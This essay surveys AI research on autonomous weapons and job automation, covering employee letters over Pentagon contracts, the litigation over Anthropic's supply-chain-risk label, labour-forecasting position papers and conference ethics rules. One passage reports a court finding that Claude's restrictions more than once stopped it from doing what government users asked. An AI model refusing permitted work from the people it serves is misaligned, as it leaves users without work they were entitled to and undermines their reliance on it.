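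According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, a US official said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. OpenAI says that its safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract, and that it told the government not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 2 March OpenAI announced a contract addition banning deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data the government has bought. This came close to addressing Amodei's concern about surveillance, but OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

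### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI began signing their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", while both companies were still negotiating with the Pentagon. They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that its rival would agree first, and argued that this could work only while the companies didn't know each other's position. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to allow "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight".

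The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) explains that they accepted signatures from current Google and OpenAI employees and checked that each signer worked there. Signers could stay anonymous to the public, and about half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The letter had close to 1,000 signatures when TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

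| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, evening | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 | Axios |
| 27 February | Almost 400 | The rest | Over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| After 28 February | Not given | Not given | Nearly 1,000 | TechRadar |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, so employees who signed were not at first opposing him. Many people still withheld their names, which suggests they thought signing could hurt their careers, or perhaps that they feared the government's reaction.

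A coalition of unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published another letter on 27 February. The coalition also urged the companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands and asked them to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, Bloomberg reported.

### The letters inside Google

More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* quotes their request that Dean help stop "any deal which crosses these basic red lines".

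Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, organised a petition to Dean, apparently the same one. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner says over 250 DeepMind employees signed. Dean, who had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018, also agreed, at Turner's request, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. But Turner wanted Dean to use his position to stop Google from making its own deal, and doesn't think Dean did.

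Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight in government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. Few AI researchers seem to do this kind of work on limiting weapons, and Turner did it outside working hours. According to Turner, Google never evaluated the proposal.

In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They went further than the February letter by asking Google to refuse all classified military work. They believed this was the only way to guarantee that nobody would associate Google with serious harm. A company can hardly check what the military does with its models on a secret network, so a ban on particular uses would be difficult to enforce.

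Twenty directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) in early May that the letter had about 1,000 signatures. If Google's share of the February letter stayed at its 28 February level of 86 percent, about 860 of that letter's signers worked at the company. So the broader demand in April seems to have attracted at least as many people at Google as the narrower one in February.

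Google announced its classified contract before the end of April. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the contract as allowing any lawful government purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner says it had restrictions, but even weaker ones than OpenAI's. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

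### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when the company gave up its work on drone footage for Project Maven after they protested. Their petition eventually drew about 4,000 signatures, and several employees resigned, IBTimes UK reports. Google then published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop technologies designed to cause harm or to enable surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.

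The 2018 petition had about four times as many signatures as either 2026 letter, even though Google was much smaller then. Someone quoted by Fortune said that organising became harder after Maven because Google cracked down on internal communication and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. The lower number of signatures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fewer employees now object to military work.

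Employees also had less bargaining power. Google set back the Pentagon's plans for AI when it left Project Maven, according to Bloomberg. By the time Google signed in 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already made deals, so a refusal would have set the military back much less. Google's managers had also seen what happened to Anthropic. "We Will Not Be Divided" had anticipated part of this problem, since one company's refusal works only if its competitors refuse too.

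### What share of the staff signed?

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, according to Axios. By 28 February, about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9 percent of OpenAI's had signed the open letter. If OpenAI still had about 3,000 employees, as one of McAleese's readers said it did in 2025, the share there would be 3 percent. About 0.5 percent of Alphabet's staff signed the April letter.

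The share was probably higher among AI researchers, because many people at Alphabet work on advertising, phones or maps and may never have seen the letters. No published count of the open letter's signers separates researchers from everyone else.

About 250 people signed Turner's petition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), about 1,000 people in product-focused roles at DeepMind could qualify for union membership, so the signers were at most about a quarter of its staff. Their share was probably much smaller, since DeepMind also employs people in other roles and countries.

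In the 2019 survey, about 45 percent of the researchers asked about autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition if their own organisation decided to research them, and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Far fewer seem to have done either in 2026. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Google had agreed to supply a general-purpose model, which an employee might find easier to accept than a project to build weapons. Some employees may also have agreed with the letters but been afraid to sign.

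The signatures show that many more people will object to autonomous weapons than name them as their main worry. Weapons had no category of their own in the 2024 University College London survey, but less than two years later, hundreds of people at two companies signed a letter partly about weapons within two days. The signers may have held the same views all along and acted only when their employers were about to make a decision.

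We can't tell how many of them signed mainly because of the weapons, though. The letter covered surveillance too, and some signers may have cared most about a government punishing a company for its contract terms. Signing also takes a few minutes, so it's weak evidence that these employees would spend their careers on the problem.

### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

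On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought the military had good reason to consider Claude unreliable. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation.

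Anthropic had said in February that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. The court's finding doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Claude may have refused those tasks for other reasons. But it makes the Pentagon's concern easier to understand, since a commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse a task halfway through a mission.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote in late November.

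### Resignations and a union

None of the employers seems to have changed its position on weapons. Anthropic has kept its limits and lost the Pentagon's business, while OpenAI and Google have kept their contracts. OpenAI came closest to a concession when it added language on surveillance, which it said was meant to clarify its principles.

Some Google employees have left. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director left in June over the military contracts. Turner published an account of resigning in July. Dean had also left by August, but nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

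Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with the many researchers who have quit because they fear AI might turn against humanity. Liguori objected to Google's current contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Turner, who worked on AI safety, also resigned over a military contract, so some people in the safety field are concerned about autonomous weapons too. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to.

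Other DeepMind employees are trying to form a union. On 12 November, two British unions asked the government body that settles such disputes to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, Bot Mutiny reports. A union official accused management of treating the staff's concerns as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith from the start. Unlike a petition, a successful ballot would be legally binding on Google, but it would not by itself give employees a say in which military contracts the company signs.

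## Job automation as a problem for AI researchers

AI researchers who object to autonomous weapons can usually avoid working on them. Job automation is harder to avoid, because a model that gets better at writing code or drafting contracts also becomes more able to replace people who do that work. In the University College London survey, 7.1 percent of answers named jobs as a main worry, yet fewer than one in a thousand papers at ten AI conferences are mainly about labour. Economists write about the subject often, and two recent position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, argue that AI researchers should study it too.

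### The future of work as a safety problem

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, complain that safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic misuse, and pay much less attention to people's livelihoods. They describe six risks:

- Companies rush out poorly tested models, which builds up "technical debt" (the later cost of quick fixes) and makes jobs insecure.
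- Automation moves faster than workers can adapt, and favours the highly skilled.
- AI companies and their investors take most of the gains, while workers lose bargaining power.
- Poorer countries come to depend on AI that others build and control.
- Students and researchers learn less when AI does the difficult parts for them.
- Companies train models on copyrighted work without fair payment, and the models then compete with the people who made it.

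In standard economic theories, people spend according to the income they expect over a lifetime, borrowing when they earn little and saving when they earn more. A teacher with a predictable career can take out a mortgage at 30 and pay it off by 55. Hazra and colleagues expect AI to make future earnings less predictable, so that workers save more as a precaution and plan around their current income. If so, automation could make even people who keep their jobs worse off.

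They also accuse AI companies of rent-seeking, which means making money through political or legal influence at everyone else's expense. Their examples include lobbying for favourable rules and monopolising training data. They argue that as AI supplies more of a skill, the skill becomes worth less, which hurts people who live on wages but not those who live on the profits.

To license the copyrighted books it wants to use, a company would have to find, negotiate with and pay millions of authors. That would be so expensive that the company may prefer to risk a lawsuit. Hazra and colleagues therefore want collective licensing, with royalties that depend on how much each person's work contributed to the model.

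Their other remedies include better unemployment insurance, retraining, and a larger role for unions in AI policy. They ask AI researchers to work on detecting AI-generated text and to release their models and data openly. They also want governments to make companies disclose their training data and watermark what their models produce. Without such a requirement, companies may avoid watermarking for fear that their text will seem less natural than their rivals' unmarked text.

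Hazra and colleagues blame competition for rushed releases, yet they recommend more competition to weaken the big companies. Open models might spread the profits more widely, but they wouldn't help a translator whose customers can now use one for free. "Technical debt" is an odd name for job loss, since a reliable, well-tested model can replace more workers than an unreliable one.

Their main evidence that jobs are already disappearing comes from online freelance work. After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent compared with posts for more manual work. Image generators led to a 17 percent fall in posts for image creation. Clients can drop a freelancer much more easily than a company can lay off its staff, so these figures may be a poor guide to ordinary employment.

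Some people think AI safety should deal only with catastrophic risks, because the stakes are highest there. Hazra and colleagues reply that a catastrophe could also build up gradually, as AI erodes the economic structures that societies depend on. They add that people have some control over society through voting and shopping, and also because it needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies might have much less reason to care what people want. This is a good reason to include extreme automation in a narrow definition of AI safety, but a fall in adverts for freelance work is a much smaller change.

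### Why forecasting jobs resembles machine learning

Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame gives AI researchers a different, scientific reason to study jobs. In *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, published at ICML, Lee (2026) accepts that labour matters for ethics and safety, but mainly argues that forecasting AI's effect on work raises problems that machine-learning researchers already study.

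The data used to forecast job automation keep changing. Early language models mostly affected jobs that involve a lot of text, but newer systems also handle images and audio, use software tools and carry out long sequences of steps. A forecasting model trained on data from 2023 might have predicted little effect on designers. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that a model is applied to data unlike those it was trained on. They have developed methods that update a model as new data arrive, or that give a range for each prediction to show how uncertain it is.

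Another difficulty is that companies buy AI where they expect the highest returns, rather than at random. Suppose a growing law firm buys an AI system and hires ten more lawyers in the same year. A naive model would learn that AI creates jobs for lawyers, although the firm's growth may explain both decisions. Staffing can also affect AI adoption, as when a company buys AI because it can't find enough workers. A model trained on these companies could be badly wrong about what would happen if the rest adopted AI too.

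Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict, because workers choose what to train for, and companies and investors choose where to put their money, based on what they expect AI to do.

In an invented example, 30 percent of accountants would be out of work in ten years if nobody reacted to forecasts. But students who hear a gloomy forecast choose other careers, so each percentage point in the forecast lowers the eventual figure by half a point. A published forecast of *f* percent then leads to an outcome of 30 − 0.5*f* percent. If the forecaster announces 30 percent, the outcome is 15 percent. If she then announces 15 percent instead, the outcome is 22.5 percent. Only a forecast of 20 percent comes true. Machine-learning researchers study this effect of forecasts on outcomes as performative prediction, and economists have worried about related problems since the 1970s.

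Lee proposes forecasting competitions in which labour specialists choose the questions and every team uses the same data. The organisers could use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that never happened would score 0.81, compared with 0.36 for someone who gave it 60 percent.

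Lee also suggests using language models to simulate workers and companies. In one project Lee describes, researchers simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers deciding whether to work, and checked the totals against official statistics. Such simulations could help researchers explore situations that have never occurred, though Lee warns that simulated people may reflect the quirks of the model instead of the population.

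This shows that machine-learning researchers could contribute, but not quite that the problem is central to their field, since epidemics and stock markets also involve changing data and forecasts that affect the outcome. Job automation is different because AI researchers cause much of the change they would be predicting, and often know before anyone else what the next systems will be able to do.

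### Will markets adjust anyway?

Lee answers two objections. The first is that forecasts are unnecessary because prices, wages and companies will adjust by themselves. Hazra and colleagues discuss a similar view and mention its best evidence, that the Industrial Revolution displaced many craftsmen but created new industries.

Lee replies that markets work through people who act on forecasts, so better forecasts help markets work. A worker can't choose sensibly between nursing and programming without some idea of what will happen to both jobs. If researchers don't supply forecasts, people will use sensational ones. Even if the economy adjusts well in the long run, many people can suffer before it does.

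This is a good answer to the claim that forecasts are useless, but a weaker answer to the other half of the objection, that nobody can make useful long-range forecasts while AI is changing so fast. Lee thinks researchers can at least test predictions about intermediate steps, such as how many companies adopt AI, but accurate predictions of those steps would not guarantee accurate predictions of wages and employment ten years ahead.

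Recent economic models give another reason not to leave everything to markets. A working paper by Eduardo Levy Yeyati, listed in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models displaced workers who queue for a limited number of retraining places. If companies automate quickly, the queue grows and some people leave the workforce permanently. Each company ignores its effect on the queue, so companies together automate faster than is best for society.

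In a related paper, Enrique Ide argues that companies automate too many entry-level tasks because they don't bear the full cost when young people fail to learn the trade. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower the long-run growth of American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. Both results come from theoretical models and depend on their assumptions, but they show how markets could adjust and still leave people worse off than necessary.

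### Should economists do it?

The other objection is that job forecasting belongs to economics. Lee answers that economists' methods are best at measuring effects under conditions they have already observed, and work less well when tasks and occupations are changing. But Lee concedes that machine learning also depends on past data, and asks for cooperation between the fields. Cooperation is a sensible aim, though more modest than the paper's title.

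Economists have made progress on some of the obstacles Lee describes. Ilse Lindenlaub and three colleagues, whose paper is also on RepEc's list, tried to explain which German occupations use AI. A measure of what AI can technically do explained 14 percent of the variation. Adding whether AI use would be profitable, given workers' productivity and wages, raised that to 60 percent. Part of the improvement comes from using adoption data to estimate what AI costs its users. They also explained existing adoption, which is easier than predicting future adoption. Still, their model includes expected returns, as Lee recommends.

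AI specialists are more obviously useful for predicting what AI will soon be able to do. Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink asked which tasks AI systems could learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewarded for success. They developed criteria with specialists in the method, then used language models to rate 17,951 tasks. Power plant operators and railway conductors scored high, although by the usual measures AI hardly affects them. Economists would have had trouble producing this result without such specialists.

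Even the usual measures of job exposure depend on judgements about AI. They give a task a score of 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, typically 0.5 if AI could do so only with extra software, and 0 if AI couldn't do so at all. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much the 0.5 matters. With the most widely used scores, which GPT-4 produced in 2023, the average exposure of American workers is 0.35. It falls to 0.15 if tasks that need extra software score 0, and rises to 0.56 if they score 1. Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle which weight is right, but AI researchers could at least estimate how soon the extra software will exist.

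### Fifty-eight papers

Silva and Oduro classed 58 of the 69,290 papers in their ten-conference count as mainly about "labor and data work". That is about one paper in 1,200, or ten a year. The category also covers the people who label data for AI systems, whose low pay and poor conditions are a different problem from automation, so probably fewer than 58 of the papers are mainly about AI replacing workers.

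However, the count surely misses some relevant papers. Each paper got only one main topic, and only papers that the sorting model had already classed as ethics could get the topic "labor and data work." The list of safety topics had no category for jobs. A paper on forecasting employment might have ended up in general machine learning, where nobody sorted papers by topic. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops. But even if they found only one relevant paper in ten, the true total would be 580, or 0.8 percent.

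Economics has no equally careful count. Mouchel and colleagues used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to collect roughly 21,000 abstracts on AI and work published since 2020. That is about 360 times as many as the 58, but the comparison is unfair because their searches required only one word such as "AI" and another such as "jobs" or "workforce", and so would have included papers on software that sorts job applications. The searches also covered business, sociology and computer science.

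A narrower search gives a much lower figure. *Analyzing the Impact of AI on Job Reallocation* covers 999 articles published between 2010 and 2025, taken from Web of Science, a database of academic journals. That is still 17 times the 58, although over a longer period.

RePEc's weekly lists of new economics papers show the current pace better. The issues of 18 May and 20 July 2026 had 16 and 28 papers on AI, and *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25* (2026) had another 21. About 20 of these 65 papers were about jobs, wages or the automation of work, as many as the AI conferences would publish in two years at ten papers a year. Working papers haven't been peer reviewed, and at least one paper on another subject appeared on two of the lists, but these problems can't explain such a large difference.

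The subject is also prominent among leading economists. AI was by far the hottest topic at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2025, according to NHPR's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) name nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, the transition to an economy with very capable AI, and safety risks. Although this economics agenda includes safety, Silva and Oduro found that the safety agendas they used did not include jobs.

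The many papers on AI and jobs do not agree on how AI is affecting employment. RePEc's list of 18 May includes a study by Lee Tucker of American workers aged 22 to 24. Their employment fell by 12 percent in the industries and states most exposed to AI in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Another study on the list, by Richard Audoly and two colleagues, examined job adverts and found little sign that AI had reduced the demand for labour.

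Both could be right, because a fall in hiring among the youngest workers may barely show up in job adverts for people of all ages. Tucker also found signs that some of the trends began around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. The disagreement means more research is needed, but economists are clearly not ignoring the question.

### Benchmarks made of paid work

AI researchers study paid work closely when they want AI to do it. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, and Lee says it works because practising engineers recognise the tasks as genuine. More recent benchmarks imitate longer office workflows or use tasks with a known economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", which defines success by comparison with workers. Lee cites the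 charter as saying that such a system is meant to do all economically valuable tasks, which slightly overstates it.

These benchmarks measure progress towards automation but not its effects. If a model's score on programming tasks rises from 40 to 80 percent, it can do more of the work, but the score doesn't show whether software companies will dismiss programmers, pay them less or build twice as much software with the same staff. Hazra and colleagues criticise a similar gap in medicine, where a benchmark can score an AI system on shortening emergency department waits and leave out the people who now make the decisions it would make.

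Lee wants more benchmarks based on whole occupations that also record what kinds of errors AI makes, how much supervision it needs and what it costs. These would help forecasters, because a system that finishes 90 percent of its tasks may still replace few people if someone has to check every answer.

However, developers can use a benchmark as a target. A realistic set of accounting tasks, with a reliable way to mark the answers, would help economists predict what will happen to accountants, but it would also give a company what it needs to train an AI accountant. Researchers could keep some tasks secret or publish only the results, but work meant to prepare people for automation could still speed it up.

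### Research at AI companies

AI companies employ researchers who study the economic effects of their products. OpenAI staff helped write the 2023 study behind the GPT-4 scores. According to Hazra and colleagues, it found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 percent. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used millions of conversations to study how people actually use its Claude models.

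In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic turned data like these into a measure of how much people use Claude for the work of each occupation. Mouchel and colleagues explain how it works. Massenkoff and McCrory first match conversations, and requests that other software sends to Claude, to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and GPT-4 had rated it feasible in 2023. Each task that counts gets a score from 0.5, if people always do it together with Claude, to 1, if they always hand it over completely. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores for each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

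Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the day writing letters, the only task in the job for which people use Claude. The job scores 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) if they always write the letters together with Claude, and 0.4 if they always leave the writing to Claude.

Only about 1,350 of roughly 18,000 tasks score above zero, but a task can score zero even if AI is useful for it. Lawyers who use a specialised legal service, for example, may not show up in Anthropic's data. And any task that GPT-4 rated as infeasible in 2023 scores zero, even if thousands of people now use Claude for it.

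The measure is still valuable, because only the companies can see how people use their models. Anthropic released its scores for individual tasks, and Mouchel and colleagues used them to adjust and test their own index. But a company that sells automation decides which data to release and which questions to ask, so outsiders can't rely on it to search thoroughly for harm.

### Where the neglect is

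Job automation is not neglected in general. Economists publish on it every week, companies study it, and governments collect data. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 2 percent reported that it had reduced their employment.

The problem of job automation seems neglected within AI research, both in the number of papers about it and compared with the effort that goes into automating work. This matters because economists can't do everything that needs doing. They can measure what happened to wages after companies adopted a new model, probably better than most AI researchers could, but they don't decide what developers build, and they usually learn what a system can do only after its release.

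An AI researcher who wants to help could therefore predict which tasks the next systems will learn, or find out how much supervision those systems need. Either would be more useful than another study of job adverts, which would probably add little. Researchers could also try to design tools that make a nurse or a junior programmer more valuable to an employer, which few economists know how to do.

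## Conference rules, incentives and the split between safety and ethics

AI researchers choose topics partly out of curiosity and conviction, but they also need funding and reviewers who will accept their papers. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS began using their power over publication to require authors to discuss how their work might affect society.

### The broader impact statement

Each paper had to include a statement on its "broader impact", covering ethical questions and future consequences for society, both good and bad. Authors who foresaw no consequences could say so, and reviewers could not reject a paper for a poor statement alone.

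Several research teams then studied the statements. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) summarises their mostly discouraging results. Authors often opted out or wrote very little, treating the statement as a formality. Those who wrote more tended to stress benefits and avoid risks, perhaps with reviewers in mind. Theoretical researchers struggled to foresee any consequences, and many computer scientists felt they had too little training or guidance for the task.

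The rule gave authors little reason to be frank. Suppose a researcher has found a faster way to recognise objects from the air. If she writes that it could help a drone choose targets, she gives reviewers a reason to hesitate, and she faces no penalty for leaving it out.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors report, among many other things, whether they have discussed possible harm to society. Answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

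The ethics review seems the better tool, since someone other than the author conducts it. Most respondents to the 2019 survey of AI researchers supported a similar review before publication. But the ethics review covers only papers that someone flags, and it comes after the research is done. Markus and colleagues also mention the Ethics and Society Review, which tries to make funding depend on whether researchers engage with ethical and social questions, at a stage when they can still change their plans.

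All these rules apply to whatever a researcher has already chosen to study. They may lead a drone researcher to add a careful paragraph about weapons to a paper, but they don't give anyone a reason to study how to limit weapons.

### Did the research change?

Machine-learning papers paid little attention to society before the rule. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the values expressed in influential papers from earlier years. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) cite that study as evidence that the field favours technical and quantitative optimisation over effects on society.

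Markus and colleagues provide some evidence on what happened next, although they mainly wanted to know whether mixed teams write more about society than teams of computer scientists alone. They collected 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 in arXiv's categories for AI, computer vision, language, and computers and society. They classed an author as a computer scientist if at least 90 percent of the author's earlier papers were in computer science or engineering. They then trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical values and social concerns, and ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. They also had a language model extract each paper's main research question, which they labelled with the same program.

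About 12 percent of the papers had a main question about society. The share was 8 percent for teams of computer scientists and 35 percent for teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine.

Computer scientists write so many papers that they now produce most of the sentences about society. Their share rose from 49 percent in 2014 to 71 percent in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26 percent to 4 percent.

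Markus and colleagues write that interdisciplinary teams consistently made up about 75 percent of teams. This must be a slip, because according to the caption of their graph, computer scientists wrote the majority of papers every year. If computer scientists had written only a quarter of the papers, they would have contributed less than a fifth of the sentences about society, based on the average rates in the paper.

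Overall attention to society rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend, so there is no sign that the NeurIPS rule, or anything else, made AI research as a whole more concerned with society. This is a weak test of the rule, since most of the papers were probably never submitted to NeurIPS. One advantage is that mere compliance with the rule would hardly affect the result, because authors usually put their impact statements in a separate section, which Markus and colleagues didn't analyse.

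Computer scientists themselves seem to say more about society in a typical paper than they did in 2014. Their share of the papers stayed about the same, while their share of the sentences about society rose by almost half. Markus and colleagues suggest that rules such as the one at NeurIPS might have contributed, that the field may have moved from basic methods to applications, or that more people trained as computer scientists may now do social science. They didn't test any of these explanations.

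The second explanation could account for a lot, because "society" in this study covers useful applications as well as harm. Medical imaging and translation were among the most common topics, and a paper on either might not discuss harm at all.

### Five reasons, mostly untested

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers on different AI harms and tried to explain why some harms get so much more attention than others. Among about 18,000 papers at the main conferences in 2025, they found ten on threats to people's thinking and mental health. The five reasons they offer for the pattern are informed guesses, and they admit in a footnote that the list is "heavily based on our perception".

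| Reason | How it would steer research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Companies work first on harms that could bring fines or a ban | The authors' judgement. The laws exist, but the authors did not test whether they changed what people study |
| Company incentives | Customers want accurate and inoffensive products, so companies study how to provide them | The authors' judgement, though it fits OpenAI's treatment of its alignment team |
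| Tangible harms | A violent image is easier to recognise than a gradual loss of skill | The authors' judgement, and partly at odds with their own counts |
| Easy progress | Academics need to publish, so they choose problems with ready data and quick results | The authors' judgement, with some support from a survey of 93 researchers |
| Industry's hold on academic topics | Companies have the money, chips and talent, so academics follow their lead | Companies clearly have more resources. Their effect on topics is the authors' judgement |

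These reasons plausibly apply to weapons and jobs too, although Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count social and economic risks. An AI company can be fined for illegal content but can hardly be fined for putting translators out of work, and no binding treaty covers autonomous weapons yet. A company that sells automation also has little to gain from showing that automation hurts people.

How tangible a harm is explains less about how much researchers study it than it seems to. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that false information is hard to identify because someone has to check the facts, yet it is one of the two most studied kinds of harm in their data. Company incentives explain this better, since a chatbot that makes things up is a bad product.

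False information is also the leading topic at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that welcomes critics of the industry. If industry determined what academics study, we might expect the topics there to be different. Companies may influence even their critics, or academics may worry about false information for their own reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who take the first view. They write that what people can say in mainstream computer science publications seems limited by "a small cohort of industrialists". Their opinion would be hard to test, because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write.

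Bo and colleagues offer more direct evidence, though only about studies that collect data from people, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents generally agreed that these studies were valuable, but technical researchers valued them less than others did. One interviewee complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric". The main obstacles to this research were a lack of time, money and participants, and many respondents also described tensions with their mentors or institutions.

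Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the average AI researcher is probably less interested in studying people than their respondents were. The obstacles to studying people matter for research on both weapons and jobs. Testing whether a soldier can judge a target in five seconds requires an experiment with people. Finding out what an AI tool does to junior programmers may require following them for a year or more, during which another researcher could publish several papers that test chatbots on ready-made questions.

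### Networks, money and the safety community

People who worry about existential risk dealt with many of these obstacles by creating their own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk formed a single community, held together by web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

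They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows its forums, chooses a career because of what she reads there and ends up building language models at a company. Such a network can give a newcomer mentors, money and readers, which many of Bo's respondents lacked. But it offers them mainly for subjects the community cares about. A student who wanted to study how AI affects nurses' wages would probably find less help there.

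Donors made this possible. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which closed that year when his exchange went bankrupt. That December Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers in AI ethics, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), which accused effective altruism of driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems.

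The community's closeness also has drawbacks for its own work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues, who noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. If everyone trusts the same few people, a mistaken assumption can survive for a long time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own system outside universities escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

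This picture fits the field in 2022 better than it does today. Government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Most recent safety papers at the main conferences have no apparent link to the specialist organisations.

The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that donors' grants alone determine what researchers study. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants, yet it attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. The comparison doesn't count the money that companies such as Anthropic spend on their own interpretability research.

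### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the safety and ethics communities apart. Many ethics researchers think that talk of unlikely future catastrophes draws money and attention away from the harm AI already does, often to people with little power. Many engineers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to use, since a call for justice, for example, doesn't tell them what to change in a model.

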